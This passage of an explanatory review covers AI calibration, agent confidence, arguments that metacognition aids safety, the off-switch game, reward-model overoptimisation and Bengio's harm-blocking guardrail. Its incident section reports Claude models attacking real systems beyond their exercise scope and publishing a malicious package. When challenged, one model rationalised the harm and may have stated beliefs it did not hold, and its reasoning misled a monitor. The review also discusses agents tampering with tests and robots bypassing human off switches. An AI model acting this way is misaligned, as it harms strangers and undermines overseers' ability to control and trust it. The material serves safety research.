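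This evidence is limited because the comparison covers only two pairs of models, and all the models are now old (the strongest were GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro). A small language model judged the responses and agreed with people 88% of the time. Reasoning also doesn't always encourage guessing. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview declined more questions than GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. The results may differ because recognising an obscure fact as unknown is a different skill from noticing that a problem lacks a number. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a carefully written system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, increased abstention, but they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness.

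### How often models guess

AA-Omniscience is a test of knowledge and restraint from the firm Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its 6,000 difficult questions in areas such as law, health and software. Models have no access to search and receive an instruction to answer only if they are confident. A grader sorts the replies into correct ($c$), partly correct ($p$), incorrect ($i$) and abstained ($a$), from which the firm computes

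$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is thus the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it answered partly right or abstained on. It is easily confused with the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gets 400 of 1,000 questions right, 20 partly right and 290 wrong, and abstains on 290. Its hallucination rate is 290/600, or 48%, but only 29% of all its replies and 41% of its attempted answers are wrong. The index uses the abstention rule with a penalty of 1, which implies a confidence threshold of 50%.

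In November 2025, only three of 36 models had an index above zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrongly and had an index near −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so its index was higher, at about −6.

Models with similar accuracy differed in how often they guessed. Grok 4 had the same accuracy as GPT-5 but a hallucination rate of 64%. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, and answered 36% of the questions correctly, which together imply that it answered about 31% incorrectly.

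A low hallucination rate does not prove that a model judges its own knowledge well. A model that never answers has a rate of zero, and the rate does not penalize a cautious model for declining questions it would have got right. The index has a milder form of the same problem, since a model that never answered would have ranked fourth in 2025. Readers need to see accuracy and the hallucination rate together.

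### Confidence over a whole task

An agent acts many times before anyone learns whether the task succeeded. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and one failure ruins it. An agent that states 95% confidence at every step is perfectly calibrated, but its chance of finishing the task depends on how the failures are related. If the steps are independent, the chance is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. If the steps all succeed or all fail together because of a shared cause, such as whether the agent misread an instruction, the chance is 95%. If exactly one step fails in every run, and each step is equally likely to be the one that fails, the chance is zero.

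For two steps with success rates $a$ and $b$ and correlation $\rho$, a formula that Lin and colleagues give amounts to

$$\text{chance that both succeed} = ab + \rho\sqrt{ab\,(1-a)(1-b)}$$

If two steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 81% with no correlation and 85.5% with a correlation of 0.5. Multiplication is valid for any number of steps if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did, but an agent's stated confidence may not be that probability. The calculation also assumes that agents cannot repair mistakes. An agent that can retry a failed search may finish far more often than the product of its step success rates.

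Lin and colleagues tested confidence over trajectories, where a trajectory is the full sequence of an agent's actions and what it observes in response. They recorded four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and compared the models' confidence at set checkpoints with whether the whole task succeeded. The models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. This baseline may be strong because a task that is still unfinished after 40 steps has often gone wrong.

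They also found that combining all the checkpoints could hide overconfidence late in a task. Similarly, Forecaster A's 70% looked calibrated overall but was too high for the Welsh questions. Figures for late checkpoints need particular care because fewer tasks last that long.

In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents act through text, steps tended to succeed or fail together, so multiplying the step success rates underestimated the reliability of both models tested. In a separate experiment on chains of questions, only one of four conditions showed such a correlation, and it was small. Developers therefore have to measure the correlation in their own system.

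Oh and colleagues found similarly weak signals on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They averaged token-based uncertainty or stated confidence over each conversation. For GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, these averages predicted success with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.69. An average may be a poor summary for such tasks, because one wrong booking can make a task fail even if thirty routine steps go well.

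### When to ask and when to stop

Agents have an option that a silent model lacks, which is to find out more. Suppose an agent has a probability $p$ of having understood a request, a mistake costs $L$, and a question to the user costs $c$ in time and annoyance. If the reply settles the matter, asking gains

$$(1-p)(1+L) - c$$

compared with acting at once. Say the agent is 80% sure and a question costs 0.3 points. If the risk is opening the wrong file, with $L = 0.1$, asking loses 0.08 points and the agent should go ahead. If the risk is emailing the wrong person, with $L = 5$, asking gains 0.9. The uncertainty is the same in both cases, so no single confidence threshold fits both. Lin and colleagues call the gain in expected utility from stepping in the intervention advantage, and argue that agents and their overseers should estimate it as well as the risk of failure.

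Asking the user a question helps only if the user has the missing information. Lin and colleagues match each source of uncertainty with a response: ask the user about an ambiguous request, look up a missing fact or defer, repeat a query to an unreliable tool, and replan after an early mistake. A total score of 50% could come from any of the four sources, so distinguishing them helps in choosing the response.

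Hou and colleagues (2024) separate ambiguity from missing knowledge by comparing a model's answers under several clarified versions of a question. Suppose a user asks how long the flight to Portland takes, and half of the model's answers are six hours and half are one hour. If specifying Oregon always gives six hours and specifying Maine always gives one, the uncertainty comes from the ambiguous question, and the agent should ask which Portland the user meant. If the answers for Maine still vary, the model lacks the information, and asking the user would waste their time.

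An agent also needs to ask at the right time. In an example from Oh and colleagues, an agent that books flights should start by asking about dates, budget and layovers and searching the database, then book once it knows enough to do so with confidence. Current models tend to ask too little. Goloburda and colleagues found that they almost never sought clarification of unclear questions. Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" usually give none for asking a question either.

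Stopping is more complicated for an agent than declining to answer is for a chatbot, because a half-finished task can be worse than one that never began. If an agent cancels a customer's old flight and then becomes unsure about the new one, stopping leaves the customer without a flight. The best time to ask or hand over the task is therefore before the first step that the agent can't undo, even if it is more confident then than it will be later.

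## The argument that better metacognition makes AI safer

A rule for when to stop is useful only if an agent notices, in the middle of a task, that it should apply the rule. People have many habits that help with this, such as rereading a calculation before relying on it or asking a colleague about an unfamiliar case. Some alignment researchers argue that AI systems would be safer if they had better habits of the same sort. The argument has four premises:

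1. Language models lack many of the skills that people use to catch their own errors.
2. Better skills would reduce work that looks convincing but is wrong, including work on alignment itself.
3. A system with mostly good aims would catch more of the actions that it would reject if it thought them through.
4. These benefits may outweigh the danger from the added capability.

### Wise machines and self-governance

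*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) bases a version of the argument on the psychology of wisdom. It defines wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that calculation can't settle, for example because the values at stake have no common scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. Some strategies, such as the rule of thumb "avoid the worst case", propose an answer. Metacognitive strategies manage these by looking for missing information, choosing between conflicting rules and checking whether the result is plausible.

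In one of their examples, a leading cardiologist realises that a patient's symptoms don't make sense to her. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better, considers whether his knowledge applies to this case, and adopts his view. A calibrated confidence score could prompt that first realisation, but she would still have to work out whom to ask and whether the advice fits.

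Johnson and colleagues expect better metacognition to make AI safer in two ways. In the near term, systems with calibrated confidence and an accurate picture of their own abilities could anticipate their failures. In the longer term, developers could align systems with sound ways of reasoning instead of a fixed set of values, since people disagree about values and change them over time. One example is a bias towards inaction, where a system doesn't act if the action risks harm by any of several conflicting human norms. Someone still has to decide which norms count, so this doesn't entirely avoid the problem of values.

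Ji and colleagues treat metacognition as a system's government of its own activity. They describe it as a chain:

$$u \to z \to a \to h_{t+1}$$

In the zip-code reader, $u$ could be the 84% confidence, $z$ the judgment that 84% is too low for this job, $a$ the decision to send the envelope to a clerk, and $h_{t+1}$ the state of the system afterwards, perhaps with a new threshold. Much research on uncertainty covers only $u$. Ji and colleagues add that the whole chain can work inside the machine and still fail in use if people misread the warning or nobody is responsible for acting on it. Both are position papers with no experiments, so the case that models lack these skills depends on other work.

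### Whether models lack the skills

*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta et al., 2025) compares how people and models reason. It draws on cognitive science to list 28 elements of reasoning. Five are metacognitive controls: awareness of one's own knowledge, awareness of the situation, strategy choice, goal management, and evaluation of overall progress. Checking a single step is a separate element.

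The researchers collected about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models. To compare people and models directly, they wrote 30 problems that need no expertise: ten story problems, ten that ask for a diagnosis and a remedy, and ten open-ended case analyses. People recruited online produced 1,346 transcripts by thinking aloud as they solved the problems, and 15 open-weight models produced 450 traces. GPT-4.1 scored each element in each trace from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present), and the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

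The models did not lack the elements. After the adjustment, 25 of the 28 appeared more often in the models' traces than in people's. The exceptions included awareness of the situation, which scored 22% higher in people, and self-awareness, which scored 7.5% higher. The bigger differences appear when right and wrong answers are separated:

| Element | People, right answers | People, wrong answers | Models, right answers | Models, wrong answers |
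|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking single steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluating overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |

Models checked their work more than people did when they were right and less when they were wrong. Their failed reasoning was also almost as coherent as their successful reasoning, while people's became visibly muddled. Li and colleagues point out that this makes a model's failures harder to spot in its reasoning trace.

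People scored higher for goal management (by 0.09) and self-awareness (by 0.11) on the open-ended problems than on the story problems, while the models scored lower on both (by 0.39 and 0.16) and checked their reasoning much less. Li and colleagues suggest that models monitor themselves mainly where an answer can be recomputed, which would fit the models' training on problems with checkable answers. The reasoning models in AbstentionBench showed a related weakness when they expressed doubt and then answered anyway.

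This supports the narrower premise that models have the skills but often fail to use them when they need them most. The comparison has several weaknesses. People who think aloud leave practised steps unspoken, and the 15 models were far less capable than the leading models of late 2026. The mix of problems may also explain part of the gap between right and wrong answers, if models made more of their mistakes on open-ended problems, where they check less anyway.

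Li and colleagues then tried to make models use the skills. They found the sequence of steps most associated with success on each type of problem and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn it into instructions. For a dilemma, the instructions were to identify the conflicting positions, list ways to resolve them and work out what follows from each. The five most accurate models gained 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, including 18.8 points on dilemmas. The five least accurate lost 3.6 points on average across all types of problem.

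The gains suggest that capable models have abilities they don't use unprompted. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the reference answers for problems without a checkable solution, so the guided answers may have scored better partly because they resembled Claude's.

### What better error-catching would fix

The case for reducing convincing mistakes is strongest in alignment research, which developers increasingly plan to hand to AI systems. If those systems get better at making complex arguments but not at finding their own errors, researchers will receive more arguments with flaws they can't find. A system that caught its own errors could read several hundred papers, work out which arguments answer which objections, and show where the real disagreements lie.

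But sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, comes at least partly from training on human ratings that favour agreeable answers. A model could notice that a user's theory is wrong and still praise it, because training rewarded praise. Better error-catching should therefore help most in work such as programming, where tests expose mistakes, and less in conversations about contested ideas, which include much of alignment research.

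The claim about good aims is that better metacognition could help an agent avoid acting against them. Suppose an agent whose training and instructions mostly favour honest work is about to tamper with the tests that check its code. If it paused to compare the plan with the rest of its instructions, it might drop the plan. The same habit could stop an agent with long-term memory from saving a new goal that conflicts with its existing ones.

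One objection is that reflection compares an action with the aims a system already has. If those aims are harmful, better reflection makes the system pursue them more consistently, and it may remove the slips that would have alerted people. Johnson and colleagues speculate that wise AI might care more about the common good, since people who reason wisely tend to. The human tendency is weak evidence about machines, because people's concern for others may depend on reputations and relationships that an AI system lacks. Johnson and colleagues also list as an open question whether someone could turn wise AI to malicious ends.

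Catching errors also makes a system more capable. An agent that notices a failed experiment sooner will do AI research faster, which leaves less time to solve the remaining safety problems. Johnson and colleagues accept that building wise AI would add risk if the alternative were to halt AI progress. But they think building it is clearly preferable to the current course, in which capabilities grow quickly without wisdom. That comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show how much faster capabilities would grow if wise AI were built.

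### Which calibration measures rise with capability

Research on calibration would add little to safety if calibration improved automatically as models became more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) examines whether two measures of calibration could be used for safetywashing, which means presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety. The Brier score was highly correlated with accuracy. Root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1% for language models on MMLU and 15.2% for image models on ImageNet.

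The difference arises because the Brier score improves with skill at the task as well as with calibration. Forecaster A was 70% confident in every answer, got 70% of them right, and scored 0.21. If it had been 90% confident in every answer and got 90% right, it would have scored 0.09, although its calibration error would be zero in both cases.

*Safetywashing* therefore recommends RMS calibration error. This prevents a developer from presenting better accuracy as better calibration, but forecaster A's method would still earn a perfect score. Convincing evidence of better metacognition would also have to show better discrimination after allowing for skill, which the M-ratio tries to measure.

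*Safetywashing* also found that RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in their base models. Calibration evidently doesn't improve automatically as developers improve their products, which is a reason to work on it deliberately. But such work could still improve capability despite the weak correlation, since a model that can predict which of its attempts will fail can focus on the others.

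### How the aims compare

Uncertainty quantification and the safety research on metacognition overlap but have different aims. The table comparing them is an interpretation, since neither literature makes the comparison in this form.

| | Uncertainty quantification | Safety research on metacognition |
|---|---|---|
| What the system estimates | The chance of error, or a range that should contain the truth | Also whether its strategy fits the problem and whether it is making progress |
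| About what | Usually one output, sometimes a whole task | Its reasoning, abilities and goals over time |
| For whom | Usually a user, an operator or another program | The system itself first, then users and institutions |
| What happens next | Usually a separate rule accepts, rejects or refers the output | The system seeks information, changes its approach, asks or stops |

Researchers in both fields want systems to detect errors and recognise the limits of what they know. A good confidence score is useful for both, and Johnson and colleagues include calibrated confidence among the benefits they want. They note that existing tests of metacognition have focused on calibration because it is much easier to measure than wise judgment. A high score on such a test is weak evidence of how a system would handle a conflict between two people's interests.

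UQ is much less informative about strategy. A 40% chance of success doesn't indicate whether an agent should check its work, look for a different method or ask for help. UQ also doesn't show whether a system has good values, because a system can accurately predict the results of a harmful plan, or whether it is honest.

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still deceive. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers with a stated confidence of 95%, and 950 are right. Suppose also that its internal estimates correctly identified five of the 50 wrong answers as false when it gave them. The calibration error is zero, as it would be if all 50 were honest mistakes, because the calculation uses only the stated confidence and the outcomes. A model with accurate internal estimates may not report them. A model can also be honest but poorly calibrated if it faithfully reports a bad estimate.

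### Claude models that mistook the internet for a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

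In July, Anthropic first attributed the break-ins to the models' false belief that their surroundings were simulated. The September assessment revised this explanation, describing the models as biased in interpreting the evidence and reckless in pursuing their tasks.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. Comparing these figures somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the copies were asked directly whether the evidence was real, while the original model often didn't address the question. The copies also didn't see the earlier context, including instructions that gave the original model a legitimate reason to discount realistic details.

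Anthropic does not analyse the incidents in terms of UQ, so applying the comparison to them is an interpretation. On this reading, part of the failure was in monitoring, which UQ methods might have improved. A fresh copy of the model that looked only at the evidence would probably have raised an alarm. Repeated sampling could have helped with another model, an internal research model that broke into third-party systems after deciding it was in a replica of the internet. When Anthropic replayed its deliberation, the model reached that conclusion only 75% of the time, which is a sign of real uncertainty.

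Better estimates alone would not have stopped Mythos 5. Anthropic edited the transcript at several points and ran the model again:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger evidence of a real system, just before the model committed to the upload | Statements that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but harmful actions stayed at about 45% |
| An unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet | The model never uploaded the package by the original route |
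| A reminder of which systems were in scope, as the latest message | The model stopped 90% of the time |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | The model stopped 40% of the time |

The first row shows monitoring improving while control stayed the same. The model's own figures support a similar conclusion. In one follow-up, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. Under the abstention rule, an action with a 95% chance of being harmless is justified only if the possible harm is less than 19 times the benefit. Here the benefit was progress in an exercise and the possible harm was an attack on strangers' computers, so a 5% chance should have been enough for the model to stop.

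When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead anyway, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. In 56% of the cases where it had acknowledged some chance of harm, this question led it to deny any. It stopped or narrowed its actions in only 7%. This counts against the hope that brief reflection will catch a bad action, because a system can use that reflection to justify the action. The internal research model responded better. It acknowledged at least some bias every time Anthropic challenged it, and in 28% of its answers it switched to concluding that the environment was real.

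Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It attacked a company with nearly the same name as the exercise's fictional target. In follow-up questions, it said the company was real 89% of the time and that it had permission 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission, it always answered that nobody had. Extra evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour, but a notice forbidding access cut how often it acted against the target from about 69% to 23%. The model was right that the company was real, which is the fact a confidence score would most naturally have covered, but it did not check whether it was allowed to act.

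It is unclear whether Mythos 5 was also dishonest. It acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences found signs of "this is real" in 44 of the 234 actions where the model called its surroundings simulated. Anthropic considers this internal evidence inconclusive because such tools can invent explanations. If the signs are genuine, the model's internal estimate was better than the one it stated, and recalibrating its stated confidence would not have explained why the two differed.

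Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's AI monitors. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's claims that everything was simulated, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results. A self-assessment can therefore make a system less safe if overseers accept it without checking it against what the system does.

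Better task design could provide some of the control that these models lacked. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of its original target going down. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, but another configuration error prevented it from stopping.

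## Uncertainty about goals and about harm

Confidence scores mostly concern facts, such as whether the company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked was real. Alignment researchers also study uncertainty about what people want, and some propose building this uncertainty into a system's objective so that the system has a reason to accept correction.

A model can be sure of the facts and still not know what to do. If someone asks for code that probes a network for weaknesses, the model may know how to write it but not whether the person has permission to use it. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, point out that an uncertainty estimate cannot by itself separate doubt about facts from doubt about which norm applies. They tested four models on 91 synthetic prompts in which aims conflicted, people with a legitimate interest disagreed, or the request left out something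 essential. The models recognised the difficulty and handled it suitably in only 13.7% of the 364 responses, or 27.2% counting partial successes. The test is a small pilot, but its results fit the earlier finding that models rarely ask what a user meant.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses a simple game to show how uncertainty about goals could lead a robot to let people switch it off. The robot's objective is to maximise value for a human, but it is uncertain about exactly what the human values. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch.

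Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. The robot's options are then worth

$$\begin{aligned} \text{act} &= 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2 \\ \text{switch off} &= 0 \\ \text{wait} &= 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6 \end{aligned}$$

Waiting is best because the human stops the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. If the action is good with probability $p$, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

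$$\min\{10p,\; 20(1-p)\}$$

| Chance that the action is good | Act | Wait | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A robot has no incentive to defer to a human when it is certain whether its action is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as for free information, which can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

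The result depends on the robot treating the human's choice as evidence. If the switch turned the robot off at random, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and being off, so waiting could never beat the better of the two.

### Where the incentive fails

Suppose the human chooses wrongly in a share $e$ of cases, whether the action is good or bad. At 60% confidence, waiting is worth $6 - 14e$, so the robot should still wait unless the human is wrong more than 43% of the time. At 99% confidence, waiting is worth $9.9 - 10.1e$ and acting is worth 9.7, so the robot should bypass any human who is wrong more than about 2% of the time. Bypassing the human is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that overrates its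 own judgment would also bypass competent adults.

Later work relaxed the original assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows the robot any belief and the human any pattern of irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the players can see the whole situation. A human who lacks information the robot has may stop a good action, which affects the robot's calculation much as a human mistake would.

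The robot's prior can also be wrong. If its designers gave the −20 outcome a probability of zero, no evidence could raise it. The robot would be sure that the action was worth +10, and if the human reached for the switch, it could only conclude that the human had made a mistake. Ryan Carey raised this objection in 2018. The objection is serious because an off switch is supposed to protect people from designers' errors, and here it works only if the designers got the prior right.

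A further objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference, is that the robot's uncertainty may not last. After watching people for years, it may have learned all it expects to learn from them, and so would learn almost nothing new from the human's decision. This would do little harm if the robot's conclusions were right, but with a bad prior it could be confident and wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about its objective. If there were other sources, the robot might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

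Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Extra doubt strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced that value, and the loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. The game shows that calibrated uncertainty about goals can give a system a motive to defer, but that motive may not survive further learning. People therefore still need a way to stop the system that doesn't depend on its beliefs.

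### Reward models and their errors

Developers of language models usually represent what people want with a reward model, a network that scores answers. People compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ to fit

$$P(\text{people prefer } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers' scores differ by 2 points, people are expected to prefer the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

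A reward model's score is only an estimate of how people would rate an answer, and a search for high scores also finds answers that the model overrates. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, and the model scores such answers at 10 but people would rate them at −5, while no ordinary answer scores above 4. If the software samples ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, it picks an answer with the trick about 1% of the time. With 1,000 answers it does so 63% of the time, and with 10,000 almost always. More optimisation therefore raises the score while making the answers worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

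Researchers study reward model overoptimisation at low cost by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They train smaller reward models to imitate it, optimise against the smaller models and score the results with the gold model. The gold score typically rises at first and then falls as optimisation continues.

One remedy is to train several reward models and penalise answers that they score differently. Suppose three models score one answer at 6, 6 and 5, and another at 12, 9 and 0. The second answer has the higher average, 7 against 5.7. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score, so it ranks the first answer higher, 5 to 0. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of 0.1, the first answer scores about 5.6 and the second 4.4.

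In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) tested both methods, mainly with reward models of 44 million parameters. They first picked the best of up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Neither method showed any overoptimisation, while simple averaging did when 25% of the training labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, both methods reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model.

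Ensembles that need less computation can also work. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared an ensemble of three separate reward models with one network that had three output layers. The reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Over 15 rounds of reinforcement learning, a reward model used alone led to overoptimisation, while the two ensembles achieved gold scores that were similar to each other and better than the lone model's.

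These results show that disagreement can expose errors that only one reward model makes. But Eisenstein and colleagues found in late 2023 that ensembles make errors harder to exploit without fully preventing it, because the members share some mistakes, as models trained on the same data often do. If all three models overrate long answers, they will agree on a long answer's high score, and the answer will look safe.

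More recently, Bao and colleagues have noted that developers usually add up scores for different values, so a high score on one can hide a violation of another. With equal weights, an answer that scores 10 for helpfulness and −4 for safety beats one that scores 2 for each. Bao and colleagues suggest keeping the scores separate and treating conflict between them as a warning.

They also object to datasets that discard examples on which people disagree. An ensemble of reward models would not necessarily detect such disagreement, because differences between its members measure ignorance about the average rating. If half of all people prefer answer A and half prefer B, every well-trained member learns that the two are equally good, so the members agree. A larger dataset would not remove the disagreement among people, because their preferences differ.

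### Refusing on the worst plausible theory

Worst-case optimisation relies on the most pessimistic reward model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to theories of how the world works. Its guardrail, a program that checks an agent's proposed actions, keeps many theories, weights them by their posterior probability and estimates how likely the action is to cause harm under each one. It blocks the action if the worst estimate from a plausible theory is above a threshold, which makes it a form of abstention.

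"Plausible" has an exact meaning here. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. Suppose there are four theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm from the action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 1% |
| C | 10% | 20% |
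| D | 5% | 90% |

With $\alpha = 0.2$, the guardrail keeps only A and B and estimates the risk at 1%. With $\alpha = 0.08$ it also keeps C, and the estimate rises to 20%. With $\alpha = 0.03$ it keeps all four, and the estimate rises to 90%. The ordinary Bayesian average is 6.8%. If the threshold for refusal is 10%, the guardrail allows the action under the Bayesian average or $\alpha = 0.2$ and blocks it under $\alpha = 0.08$ or $\alpha = 0.03$.

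Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ its prior probability. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \text{ kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

The proof uses the fact that when the true theory generates the data, one divided by its posterior probability never rises on average. If the prior probability is 1%, this quantity starts at 100, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 2,000. The posterior probability of the true theory therefore has at least a 95% chance of always staying above 0.05%. If $\alpha$ is below 0.0005, the true theory then stays on the list, so the maximum can't be lower than the true theory's estimate.

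Unlike conformal prediction, this bound doesn't need exchangeable data, so it can hold when conditions change. But it requires that the true theory is one of the candidates and has a prior probability above zero. It also requires exact posterior probabilities, which nobody can compute for a large neural network, and a definition of harm that allows its probability to be calculated under every theory.

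The bound also covers sensor tampering. One theory might predict when harm occurs, and another when a sensor records harm. Both fit the data equally well as long as the sensor works, so a guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both. If the first theory counts interference with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to interfere.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit problem, a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten yes/no features, and one of 1,024 possible hidden rules determined which features raised the payout. A payout above a set level made the machine explode and ended the game, which otherwise lasted 25 turns. An agent that pursued high payouts therefore also raised its risk of an explosion.

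Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with $\alpha$ near zero rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent died often. Values in between gave results similar to those of the ordinary Bayesian average. Because the hidden rule's prior probability was 1 in 1,024, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The guarantee holds at that level, but in this test the guardrail then blocked nearly every action and left the agent little it could usefully do.

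Even a guardrail given the true rule failed when its threshold was 10%, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of killing the agent. A limit on the risk of each action must therefore account for how many actions the agent will take.

The 2024 paper's open problems include excessive caution, computing the posterior, defining harm and stopping an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator. The last of these is another case of overoptimisation. An agent that proposes actions until one passes is searching for the estimator's errors, just as sampling thousands of answers finds the errors of a reward model.

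### Scientist AI and LawZero

Using the bound requires a system that can generate theories and estimate their probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part generates explanations of the data, giving simpler ones a higher prior probability, and the other averages over them to estimate the probability of an answer to a question. The system is meant to predict what agents will do without having goals of its own. It could help scientists directly or act as a guardrail for other AI systems.

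The preference for simple theories is a problem for the 2024 bound. In the proposed prior, a theory's probability halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. If the true theory needs even 100 bits more than the simplest ones, its prior probability is below $10^{-30}$, and $\alpha$ has to be smaller still. The guardrail would then have to account for a vast number of improbable theories that predict harm, until the data had ruled them out.

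Under the 2025 proposal, researchers would in the short term fine-tune an existing model to produce explanatory hypotheses and use it as a guardrail. In the long term, they would train a new system from scratch, which should avoid the human-like drives that a model can pick up by imitating text. The guardrail would have to be at least as capable as the agent it watches. Users could turn a pure predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers, so the plan includes a second copy of the system to screen questions and answers.

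In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, to build Scientist AI. LawZero's initial funding was $30 million, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* (2025). LawZero's main result so far is a formal safety argument, presented in Bengio, Richardson and colleagues' *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). The argument addresses one danger, that the predictor develops hidden goals during training and underestimates harm in order to pursue them.

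Two design choices are meant to prevent this. Software rewrites most training text as reports, so that "X" becomes "this source claimed X", and the truth of X becomes a separate question for the predictor. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens in the world after it gives an answer. The safety argument then groups possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective and proves that

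$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C \times R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most 0.1%.

The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that $C$ and $R$ are small. Neither can be computed directly in practice. Testers could show that $R$ is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that it is small. To suggest how rare dangerous predictors might be, the paper gives the example of a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users before serious harm resulted. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share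 that make all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. The paper describes this figure as illustrative, and independence is doubtful because a single tendency, such as rating gradual manipulation as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors.

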